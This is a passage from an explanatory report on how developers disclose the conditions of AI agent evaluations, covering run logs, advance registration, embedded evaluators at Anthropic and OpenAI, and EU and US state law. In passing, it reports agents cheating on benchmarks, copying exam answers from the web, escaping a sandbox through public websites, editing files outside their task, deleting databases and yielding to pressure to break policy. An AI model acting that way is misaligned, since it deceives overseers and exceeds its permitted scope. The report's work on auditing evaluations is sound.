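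| Tests at risk of contamination | Part of the set at most | The private part, which impartial third parties are well placed to keep | No explicit rule, but ISED's worry about training on test data implies withholding the private part |

Developers therefore learn the most about their own weaknesses but should probably not see the private tests. ISED does not list commercial secrecy as a reason for withholding information, so the guidance gives little support to a developer that wants to hide its scaffold.

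ISED advises evaluators to leave out of public reports any feature of the metrics, protocol and test sets that could help someone misuse a model. This wording is probably too broad, because a cautious evaluator could use it to justify omitting the number of attack attempts, which is very informative to readers and would hardly help an attacker.

### What run logs can confirm

Suppose a report states that each attempt had a limit of 10 million tokens, that the agent had no internet access, and that 2% of attempts crashed. Someone with the complete logs of those attempts can count the tokens, look for web requests and count the crashes, but can't tell from them whether the tester ran the whole benchmark four more times and deleted the results.

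Logs can also reveal problems the tester didn't know about. Kirgis and colleagues demonstrated this on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, using runs from 13 models. They first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed or on which more capable agents did relatively worse. They then gave two language models the prompt, log, submission and reference answer for each case, but not the grader's verdict, and asked whether the agent should have passed. Finally, the researchers checked each question by hand.

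They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had reference answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing these tasks raised the average share of tasks that agents solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

The two averages imply that agents almost never passed the faulty tasks five times in a row (about 1.6% of the time). Some increase was inevitable because the researchers started by looking for tasks that agents nearly always failed. But they also identified specific faults, many of which another team had already found. Outsiders could not have done this work on a private benchmark, which is a drawback of keeping tasks secret.

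The researchers also used the logs to measure how often agents gave in to pressure to break the airline's policy, which the score omits. On the 13 sound tasks where the simulated customer applies this pressure, GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two had similar consistency scores. A company would want to know this before choosing between them.

Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that make log-analysis tools, including UK AISI, Transluce and Apollo Research, so they have some interest in promoting log analysis. They accept that it isn't sufficient by itself and that the language models reading the logs can make mistakes. They therefore recommend checking a sample of the models' labels by hand, preferably on logs that nobody used to develop the criteria. How much checking is needed depends on the claim. A single confirmed case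 is enough to show that an agent can delete a database, but estimating how often it does so requires reliable labels throughout.

A log is also hard to interpret without knowing the conditions of the test. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) uses logs to check the quality of a run of Cybench's 40 hacking tasks, and first describes the environment, the tools and what the agents had been told. The agents knew they were solving cybersecurity tasks but were not explicitly told it was an evaluation. A reader who didn't know this might misread an agent's remark about being tested.

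The model's private reasoning is often the most revealing part of a log, because it may show an intention to cheat before the agent acts on it. It is also the part outsiders are least likely to get. Transluce, for example, had to negotiate special access to see the reasoning of OpenAI's models.

### Digests and advance registration

If a report gives the digest of the environment image, anyone with a copy of the image can compute its digest and compare the two. A match doesn't prove that the tester used that image, but it helps people avoid accidentally using a different version, with almost no effort.

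Testers could also publish digests of material they keep private, such as a complete log archive, on the day they release a score. If an auditor later received the archive, a matching digest would show that nobody had altered it since that day, but not that it was complete to begin with.

Selective reporting needs a different remedy, because a tester may never mention some runs. PREP-Eval is a protocol for planning, registering and reporting evaluations. Evaluators set their goals, design the test, then write a plan and register it before they begin. They can change the plan later, but must document and justify each change.

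Carro and colleagues borrow the idea from medicine, where most jurisdictions require researchers to register clinical trials and get approval in advance. Before these requirements, drug companies had often hidden results showing that a drug was ineffective or had side effects. AI developers have a similar incentive to publish only flattering results. Carro and colleagues found that recent model reports from some of the largest developers gave very limited information about why the developers included particular benchmarks, or whether they had tested the model on others and left those out.

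A registered plan for an agent test could fix the task list, scaffold, budget, number of attempts, treatment of crashes and number of full runs. A reader who saw five planned runs but only one published score would know to ask about the other four. The plan could also include a rule for rerunning broken attempts, so that reruns after ordinary technical faults wouldn't look suspicious.

Registration is a weaker safeguard for a developer testing its own model than for a clinical trial. A drug company can't easily run a secret trial on thousands of patients, but a developer can run a benchmark overnight, see the score and then register the plan. Developers may also be unwilling to reveal an unreleased model through a public registration. They could lodge the plan with a trusted body or publish only its digest, but neither would stop them from testing first. PREP-Eval presents itself as particularly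 valuable for small and medium-sized teams without established procedures, which may benefit from the planning even if nobody checks their work.

### Evaluators inside the company

Someone with access to a developer's internal records is much more likely to find discarded runs. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside evaluators often get limited model access, information and time. Tests just before a release can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the most serious risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before customers get it.

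On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Evaluators are supposed to examine that information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

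A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. The terms of each arrangement differ:

| Evaluator and company | Work and access | Publication |
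|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with company equipment, workspace and internal tools; assesses risks | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; studies whether models try to subvert their developers' control | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December; reviews OpenAI's internal alignment tests and many run logs | OpenAI can request redactions; no public results on internal-only models |
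| METR at OpenAI | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, with access to its logs and monitoring records | Publishes independently, subject to OpenAI's general terms |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyses the inside of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He also quotes a restriction that bars Apollo from publishing information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits publicly essential to the deal.

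OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but several researchers thought the agreements fell well short of that. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), one critic said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

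Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access, but Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, which is a significant restriction given Apollo's argument that serious risks can arise before release. The public will have to rely on the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full findings.

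Transluce isn't taking payment, but it hopes to return for a fuller assessment in early 2027, and an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1, the standard Transluce will use to document its working conditions, can't address this incentive.

### Access without evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (September 2026), published after leading companies had promised to give evaluators access, discusses how to ensure that the results are useful. The distinction between access and evidence matters because an evaluator with extensive access may still be unable to give the public much reason to believe a conclusion.

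METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but the redactions leave readers relying heavily on METR's judgement. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have reached a different conclusion from the same documents.

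METR could at least tell readers that the redactions mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Redactions were much less of a problem in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR states there that, apart from cases noted in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions, so readers can reasonably put more weight on that report's published argument.

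Repeatable tests would also help. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, considers them important, along with access and expertise. If an evaluator inside a company publishes a test's protocol and budget, outsiders can at least try a similar test on the released model.

None of the arrangements is mainly for checking the benchmark scores in model reports. Transluce's comes closest, because it covers OpenAI's internal alignment tests and their logs. An embedded evaluator could check a headline score fairly quickly by comparing the reported settings with the stored ones, counting the full runs and reading a sample of the logs.

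### Which fields can be public

| Field | Safe to publish | Needs a trusted reader |
|---|---|---|
| Model and scaffold | Model version, settings, scaffold name and version, tools, handling of long contexts | Private prompts and scaffold code |
| Budget | Limits, average use, share of attempts that hit a limit | Usually nothing |
| Attempts and scoring | Counts of every outcome, exclusions and reasons, scoring rules, one row of results per task | The text and answers of private tasks |
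| Environment | Software versions, digests, network rules, dates | Passwords and internal addresses |
| Attacks | Number, source, attackers' effort and knowledge, success at several limits | Working attacks and ways around safeguards |
| Safeguards | Which were on, and how the tested system differed from the released one | Detection rules that would help someone avoid them |
| Run logs | Redacted logs for public tasks | Logs with personal data, private tasks or dangerous content |
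| Other runs | Number of full runs and of set-ups tried | The internal records that confirm those numbers |

Almost everything in the middle column is a number, a name or a short description that a tester who keeps proper records will already have. For items in the right-hand column, the public report should name the trusted reader, describe what they saw and state whether they agree with the conclusion. It should also say who chose and paid the reader, and whether the developer removed anything from the reader's account.

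## Do any laws require these details?

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the three US state laws on the most advanced AI models would require a developer to publish an agent's scaffold, token limit or number of attempts. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice comes closest. Developers who sign it have to explain to a regulator, but not to the public, how they ran their safety tests.

These rules also cover only tests for very serious dangers, such as help with weapons or large cyberattacks. The hypothetical developer that reported 62% on a software benchmark could have published only that number without breaking any of these rules.

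### The AI Act

The Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose effects could spread across society. Better Regulation's *Annex XI* (2024) reproduces the list of documents these providers need, which includes "a detailed description of the evaluation strategies, including evaluation results". This description covers the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying limitations. Where applicable, providers must also describe their arrangements for adversarial testing, such as red-teaming.

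The annex doesn't name any run conditions. A provider could hardly describe an agent test in detail without mentioning the scaffold, and one that gives pass@5 as the metric has disclosed the number of attempts. But "detailed" is open to interpretation, so a provider could leave out the token limit or 23 excluded tasks and still argue that it had complied.

Providers give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They don't have to publish it.

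### What the Code of Practice adds

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter, as the experts explain in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the final text of 10 July 2025 on an unofficial website. Providers can use the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act, but following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

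Signatories send the AI Office a Model Report for each new model. For every evaluation relevant to a systemic risk, it has to include:

- the results, the tasks, how the testers ran the evaluation and how they scored it;
- how they elicited the model's abilities;
- how the scores compare with human baselines, between versions of the model and between evaluation settings;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, which for an agent can be run logs;
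- the access and resources that internal and outside testers had.

The Code covers scaffolds and budgets in its rules on elicitation. Appendix 3 lists "test-time compute" (computing a model uses while it works), scaffolding and tools among the things testers might adapt to get the best performance. Testers also have to match both the elicitation skills of the relevant attackers and the scaffolds and tools that customers are likely to use. A signatory that explains how it did this will have to say something about its scaffold and budget. It doesn't have to give a number, though, so "we allowed ample computing time" might be enough.

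Five run logs won't reliably reveal problems. If an agent cheated in 5% of its attempts, a random sample of five would include at least one of those attempts only about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). The AI Office can ask for more samples, and would have good reason to for any test that a safety claim depends on.

Appendix 3 also requires the tests themselves to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the results are as accurate as possible within the test and free of methodological flaws that could undermine them. Reproducibility means someone with the same data, code and conditions can get consistent results.

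The Code's glossary lists example ways to demonstrate each quality, and several would amount to good disclosure. For internal validity, a provider might disclose the "environmental parameters", rerun the test under different conditions and inspect the run logs in detail. For external validity, it might document how the test environment differs from the real world. For reproducibility, it might securely give the AI Office the evaluation code, data, environment and elicitation techniques. Because these are only examples, a signatory can show that its tests are rigorous in other ways.

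Signatories have to give the AI Office the full report by the time they put the model on the EU market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. If the AI Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can provide the full report up to 15 business days late. It has to provide an interim report that justifies the release, but that report doesn't have to include evaluation details. Customers could therefore be using a model for three weeks before the AI Office learns how the developer tested it. Signatories also keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years and provide it on request.

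Signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary includes high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, and signatories can remove sensitive commercial information. They don't have to publish one for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one.

Outsiders may learn more from independent tests than from the summary, since evaluators can report their own run conditions in full. Unless the model qualifies for the same exemption, signatories have to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories can't normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

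### The Commission's new powers

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their market access, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). The power to evaluate may matter most for disclosure. For example, if a provider reports that its agent failed a hacking test, the AI Office could repeat the test with ten times the token budget.

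The Commission enforces the Act, not the Code, which limits how far fines can improve reporting. A provider facing a fine for omitting a token limit could argue that the annex never mentions one. That defence would be much weaker if the provider had refused the AI Office's request for the limit, so specific requests are probably the Office's best way to get these details.

A recent amendment to the Act may also help with oversight of agents. Since 27 July 2026, the AI Office has been solely responsible for overseeing AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. When a company sells an agent built on its own model, the same regulator can ask about both the model and the scaffold.

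### California, New York and Illinois

Three US states have passed very similar laws for large developers of frontier models. California's SB 53, whose core section appears in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, took effect on 1 January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect the same day, but its rules on frameworks and audits begin a year later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

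All three laws require a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. In the New York and Illinois laws, such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish "summaries" of its "assessments of catastrophic risks" and their results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved.

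| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | "describes how" the developer "approaches" risk assessment and other topics | "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" them | Same wording as California |
| Assessments and results | Summaries | Summaries | Summaries in a "machine-readable format" |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
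| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

New York's "in detail" requirement applies to the developer's plan for assessing risk, not the results of any particular test. Illinois requires machine-readable summaries "to facilitate verification of model claims", but a summary containing only the words "low risk" could still be machine-readable. A developer in any of the three states could comply with a paragraph stating that it tested the model's hacking ability and found no catastrophic risk. California and Illinois describe fuller disclosure, in line with industry best practice, as "encouraged, but not required".

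The rules on false statements are stronger. All three laws prohibit a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk", unless the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a developer gives its agent 10 million tokens for "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack that no model in UK AISI's tests finished with fewer than 30 million. The agent fails, and the developer announces that its model can't carry out such attacks. If the developer knew that a larger budget would change the result, the announcement would probably be misleading. But if it wrote only that the model "did not complete the attack in our tests", the statement would be true, and a regulator would have to show that leaving out the budget made it misleading. The rules therefore seem better at deterring exaggerated claims than at getting developers to report run conditions.

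### Which conditions the rules reach

In this table, "by implication" means that a developer would find it hard to meet a general duty without giving the detail.

| Condition | AI Act, Annex XI | Code of Practice | SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | By implication | Expressly, as an example of elicitation | Not at all |
| Budget | By implication | Expressly, as "test-time compute" | Not at all |
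| Attempts | By implication | By implication | Not at all |
| Excluded tasks | Not at all | By implication | Not at all |
| Attack set | By implication | By implication | Not at all |
| Safeguards | By implication | Expressly | Not at all |

The Code is firmest on safeguards, because signatories must compare the risks with safeguards in place against the risks when testers have fully elicited the model. The state laws require developers to summarize the steps they took under their frameworks. Those steps could include safeguards, but the summary doesn't have to show which ones were on during a test.

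### How a voluntary standard can become binding

A developer can make a standard binding on itself by putting it in its framework. All three state laws require the framework to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The developer must then follow what it wrote. If a company's framework stated that it reports all dangerous-capability tests according to STREAM, leaving the active safeguards out of a report could break the law. In New York, a first violation could cost up to $1 million. A promise to follow NIST AI 800-2, NIST's draft guidance on benchmark evaluations, would be binding in the same way.

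The weakness of this route is that a company can avoid it by promising less. A framework that says the developer "considers relevant standards" also complies. A company can also withdraw a firm promise, although it has to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

A code or law can also refer to a standard directly, as the Code already does for security. Signatories have to describe how far their protections align with international standards or other guidance, and the Code names *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND, as an example. Nobody has to follow RAND's advice, but a signatory that departs from it can expect questions. The Code has no equivalent reference for reporting evaluations, though one could be added in a single sentence.

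Illinois has a stronger version, in which state officials can designate a federal guidance document as an alternative way to comply with the law. A developer that opts in and then fails to meet the document's standards violates the Illinois law, even if the federal government published the guidance as voluntary. A reporting standard alone won't qualify, because the document must also cover incident reporting and independent audits. A separate bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have given developers some protection from liability for catastrophic harms if they met certain safety requirements. They could meet those requirements by agreeing to be bound by the EU's. According to BillTrack50 (2026), the last action on the bill was its return to the Assignments committee on 22 May.

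Audits are a third route. The law firm Akerman points out that California and New York have no clear way to check that developers follow their own frameworks. Illinois's annual audits are meant to fill that gap. The auditor gets access to unredacted material and checks compliance with the whole section of the law that covers frameworks, summaries and false statements. A careful auditor would want to see the token limit and at least some logs before judging whether a claim about a hacking test is misleading.

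Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the Act doesn't name any that are specific to AI. If auditors agreed on a list of run conditions to check, developers would have to start recording them. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that the field has about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. Other governments may also require such audits. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes a draft federal bill under which government-licensed organisations would audit large developers, and a Virginia law that directs officials to study a similar system.

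The Illinois law is more specific about how auditors report their work than about how developers report theirs. An audit report must describe its methodology, the information the auditor reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest. The developer then publishes a redacted version. As DLA Piper notes, the state has no explicit right to see the original, whereas the AI Office gets signatories' Model Reports almost entirely unredacted.

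Customers could require these details too. Thompson Coburn's *Illinois's New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* advises companies to consider developers' transparency reports and audit summaries when they buy AI products. A large buyer could go further and require by contract that the seller disclose the scaffold, budget, number of attempts and excluded tasks for any agent score it quotes. Unlike the laws, such a clause could cover ordinary coding and customer-service benchmarks, the ones most buyers care about. But it would bind only that seller, and other readers would benefit only if the seller published the details.

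### Should the law name the fields?

New York's legislature has already made much of the case for doing so. It found that developers' voluntary disclosures are not all consistent or sufficient, and that "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures" are necessary. But the law requires summaries without specifying their contents, so two developers could comply with documents that a reader can't compare. The sponsor of the Illinois law, Senator Edly-Allen, similarly described its purpose as "setting clear expectations for transparency" in Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. A requirement to state the token limit would be much clearer than a requirement to summarize assessments, and an auditor could check compliance in minutes.

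A legal duty would also help developers who want to be open. A company that reports that 22% of its agent's attempts ran out of budget may look worse than a rival that has the same problem but doesn't report it. If both have to publish the figure, the first company is no longer at a disadvantage for being honest.

The main argument against requiring these details by law is that agents change faster than legislation. Any fixed form can go out of date or encourage box-ticking, but one written into a statute would be especially hard to correct. And since developers largely decide which tests to run under their frameworks, a heavy reporting burden on each test might lead some to run fewer.

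Politics also matters. California's governor vetoed a broader bill in 2024, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" in its analysis. If several states required slightly different forms, it would be a nuisance for developers and wouldn't help readers much.

These are good reasons to keep a long technical list out of a statute, but they are weaker against a short list that a regulator can update. New York could adopt such a list, because the office that will administer RAISE can make rules to implement the law and consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would improve safety and transparency. The office could require developers to disclose the scaffold, budget, attempts, exclusions and safeguard settings for each assessment they rely on, and revise the list as agents change. Developers could still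 redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger the public, as long as they explained the redactions as far as they safely could.

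## Have developers changed what they report?

Anthropic now publishes some run conditions that it used to leave out, and there are smaller signs of change at OpenAI. It is much harder to show that reporting standards contributed to this, because new laws, public criticism and competition for customers also gave developers reasons to disclose more.

### What would count as evidence

A convincing study would check the same fields in reports from before and after a standard appeared. It would also need a comparison group, since reports might have become more detailed anyway. STREAM covers only chemical and biological tests, so reporting on coding benchmarks is a natural comparison. If STREAM changed what developers report, reporting on the chemical and biological tests should have improved more.

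Suppose a developer's reports covered 10 of 20 fields for both biology and coding tests in 2025, and a year later they cover 15 for biology and 14 for coding. Most of the improvement in biology probably has a cause other than STREAM. But the comparison could understate STREAM's effect, because a team that learns to document its biology tests well may start doing the same for coding.

Timing alone can't show what caused any change in reporting, because several possible causes overlapped. Between the summer of 2025 and September 2026, the EU finished its Code of Practice, California's law took effect and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers. STREAM, NIST's draft and OpenAI's playbook also appeared in that period. Agent tests also require more description than short-question tests, so reports may mention scaffolds more often only because more of the tests need one.

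### Three reports from before STREAM

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, published in October 2025, Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti compared the model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard. Developers published these reports between April and June 2025, before STREAM came out in August. The study therefore provides a baseline, but it can't show what effect the standard had.

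For most of the tests, two of the three researchers independently scored every criterion and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to resolve disagreements, usually by consensus and occasionally by majority vote. They also sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before they finished.

STREAM has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, which leaves 23 for a report to meet. Of these, 16 were at least partly met for at least one test in at least one of the three reports, and eight of the 16 were fully met at least once. No report even partly met the other seven. The counts for individual tests were much lower. The Gemini report at least partly met no more than 5 of 19 applicable criteria for any test, and the Opus 4 report no more than 11 of 23. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

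Three of the seven missing criteria matter a lot to anyone checking a safety claim: a sample question, a full description of the elicitation, and the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Developers may have disclosed some details of elicitation despite the zero, since a report that described the tools but not the prompts would still miss the minimum.

One of the researchers' examples shows how omissions can mislead. All three reports used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to troubleshoot laboratory work. OpenAI used a format with one correct answer per question, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models in a harder format that requires finding every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The o3 report did name its format, but readers couldn't tell from it that the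 format might hide an improvement. In OpenAI's defence, SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out, and OpenAI explained very clearly how it had altered a different test.

In the other example, Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. The researchers added human experts' scores from other publications and found that Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The human scores for the virology test came from the harder format, so that comparison favors the model. Even so, readers who learn that Gemini performs about as well as an expert could reach very different conclusions about danger than readers who learn only that it beats earlier Gemini models.

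Each company did something that the others didn't. For the virology test, Google gave labelled confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no labelled confidence intervals. The researchers reasonably conclude that developers could improve their reporting a good deal just by copying each other.

This baseline covers tests of a single danger in only three reports, which the researchers chose partly because they were among the most detailed available. Reed and his colleagues accept that others could score some criteria differently. Reed and both colleagues also helped write STREAM, whose criteria came partly from gaps in developers' reports, so gaps in these three reports aren't surprising.

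Reed and his colleagues also had the impression that model reports had already been getting more detailed. To credit STREAM for added detail in 2026 reports, the improvement over 2025 would have to be larger than the existing trend.

### What Anthropic disclosed in September 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. The two names refer to the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is for general use, while Mythos 5.1 has looser restrictions on biology and hacking and is available only to vetted users.

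The table shows what Anthropic discloses in its entries for two results. One is from Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 command-line tasks. The other is from a test of whether the model, working as a coding agent, refuses requests such as writing malware.

| Condition | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Malicious coding requests |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Mythos 5.1: 60.9%; Fable 5.1: 55.8% | Refused 90.3% of malicious requests; helped with 98.4% of permitted ones |
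| Scaffold | Claude Code in "bare" mode, no version number | Claude Code with its standard tools and system prompt, no version number |
| Budget | Maximum thinking effort; no token or time limit stated | No limit stated |
| Attempts | 10 per task for Mythos 5.1 and 15 for Fable 5.1, averaged | 10 per request |
| Excluded tasks | None, judging by the number of attempts | None, judging by the number of attempts |
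| Attack set | Not applicable | 61 malicious and 61 permitted requests, with examples |
| Safeguards | Scores for both configurations | Extra production safeguards off |

This is far more than the hypothetical developer disclosed with its 62%. A reader can tell that the Terminal-Bench scores are averages, not the best of ten attempts. The 660 attempts also equal ten for each of the 66 tasks in the full set, so Anthropic doesn't seem to have dropped any.

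The main gap is the budget. The entry reports "maximum effort" but not how many tokens the agent used. A reader could look up Terminal-Bench's time limits, but only Anthropic knows how many attempts ran out of time. The entry also omits how many attempts crashed.

Even the margin of error needs some interpretation. Anthropic gives a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points for Terminal-Bench 4.0 without stating how it calculated it. The figures match the formula for independent attempts,

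$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the score and $n$ is the number of attempts. For Fable 5.1, with a score of 0.558 over 990 attempts, this gives 1.6 points. But 15 attempts at one task reveal less about how the model would do on new tasks than single attempts at 15 different ones.

Anthropic makes a similar point about Terminal-Bench-Science, a related set of 70 research tasks. For two-thirds of them, a given model succeeds either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time. The standard error there is about twice as large despite a similar number of attempts, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. The smaller margin is fine for comparing Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1 on the same 66 tasks, but it is probably too narrow for predicting how either model would do on other work.

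Anthropic also compares its own results for older models with the public leaderboards, which used the same scaffold:

| Model and benchmark | Anthropic's score | Public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 52.3% | 51.8% |
| Claude Fable 5, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 42.0% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, Terminal-Bench-Science | 29.0% | 30.0% |
| Claude Fable 5, Terminal-Bench-Science | 24.7% | 21.4% |

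The differences are small and go in both directions. If the leaderboards' runs were independent of Anthropic's, this is better evidence of honest reporting than a completed form would be. It is also a clear improvement on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Anthropic's scores didn't match the leaderboard's. But much of the improvement is due to the benchmark's maintainers, who loosened the time limits and gave some tasks more memory and processing power. Anthropic also found that the choice of scaffold now distorts results less, which a reporting standard couldn't have achieved.

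### Exclusions, cheating and cost

Anthropic is more open about exclusions elsewhere in the same report. ProgramBench asks an agent to rebuild 200 programs from their compiled versions and documentation. Anthropic left out 34 because even the original programs scored below 0.9 on the hidden tests, which suggests the tests were unreliable. Anthropic also states that it used the benchmark's own scaffold but removed the six-hour time limit. Without that disclosure, readers might compare Fable 5.1's score of 87.6% with one from an agent that had to stop after six hours.

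The entry for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, comes close to meeting the stricter proposals. When the model could use the web, Anthropic capped each attempt at a million tokens in total, didn't use compaction, and blocked websites known to discuss the exam, which it lists in an appendix. It also restricted the tool for opening web pages after finding that a model could use public websites to run its own code outside the sandbox. Another Claude model reviewed every run log for answers taken from websites that discuss the exam, and Anthropic marked confirmed cases as wrong.

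Anthropic doesn't say how many answers it marked wrong for this reason, so readers can't work out what the score would be under a different rule. Three such answers out of 2,500 would hardly matter, but 150 could have lowered the score of 65.0% by up to six points.

Leaving out outcome counts can also make a figure puzzling. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused 84.68% of 112 harmful computer-use tasks, averaged over runs with and without thinking. One attempt per task in each mode couldn't produce that percentage, but 94 refusals out of 111 would. Perhaps one task failed to run, but a one-line count of outcomes would have explained the figure.

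For Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic published only the higher of two scores. In the new report, it describes Fable 5.1's results at the model's best effort level on FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, but also charts the score and cost at every other level. Fable 5.1 scores highest at medium effort (63.6%), slightly below the older Fable 5 at a higher setting (64.9%). At high effort, Fable 5.1 more often edits files outside the scope of the task, which the grader counts as a failure.

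That is an improvement in disclosure, but it is only one benchmark, and the Opus 4.1 scores came from a launch announcement rather than a full model report.

**Cost.** Anthropic now gives costs for several benchmarks, which none of the agent papers in the audit of twelve did. On a coding benchmark run by Cursor, Fable 5.1 scored 68.0% at $3.53 per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.2% at $5.69. Anthropic advertises the new model as cheaper to run, so it has a commercial reason to publish these figures. Publishing them for a model that costs more than its rivals would be stronger evidence that its reporting has changed.

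Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published on 28 May 2026, gave the wrong token budget for one test. Six days later, Anthropic changed "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget". A test result could imply very different abilities under these two budgets. The error shows why outsiders should be able to check the stated conditions, since even a careful developer can get them wrong.

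### When the safeguards change the score

Anthropic's clearest change in reporting concerns safeguards, and it followed public criticism. In July 2026, users complained that Fable 5 had become less capable. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post about the 5.1 release, paddo (2026) recalls that an outside benchmark company found the cause in a day. A classifier was passing the hardest tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 itself hadn't changed.

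When Anthropic released the 5.1 models in September, it put the scores with looser and stricter safeguards in one table for the first time. According to paddo, Anthropic says in a footnote that the cyber safeguards caused the 5.1-point gap on Terminal-Bench (about three of 66 tasks), although the tasks don't involve hacking.

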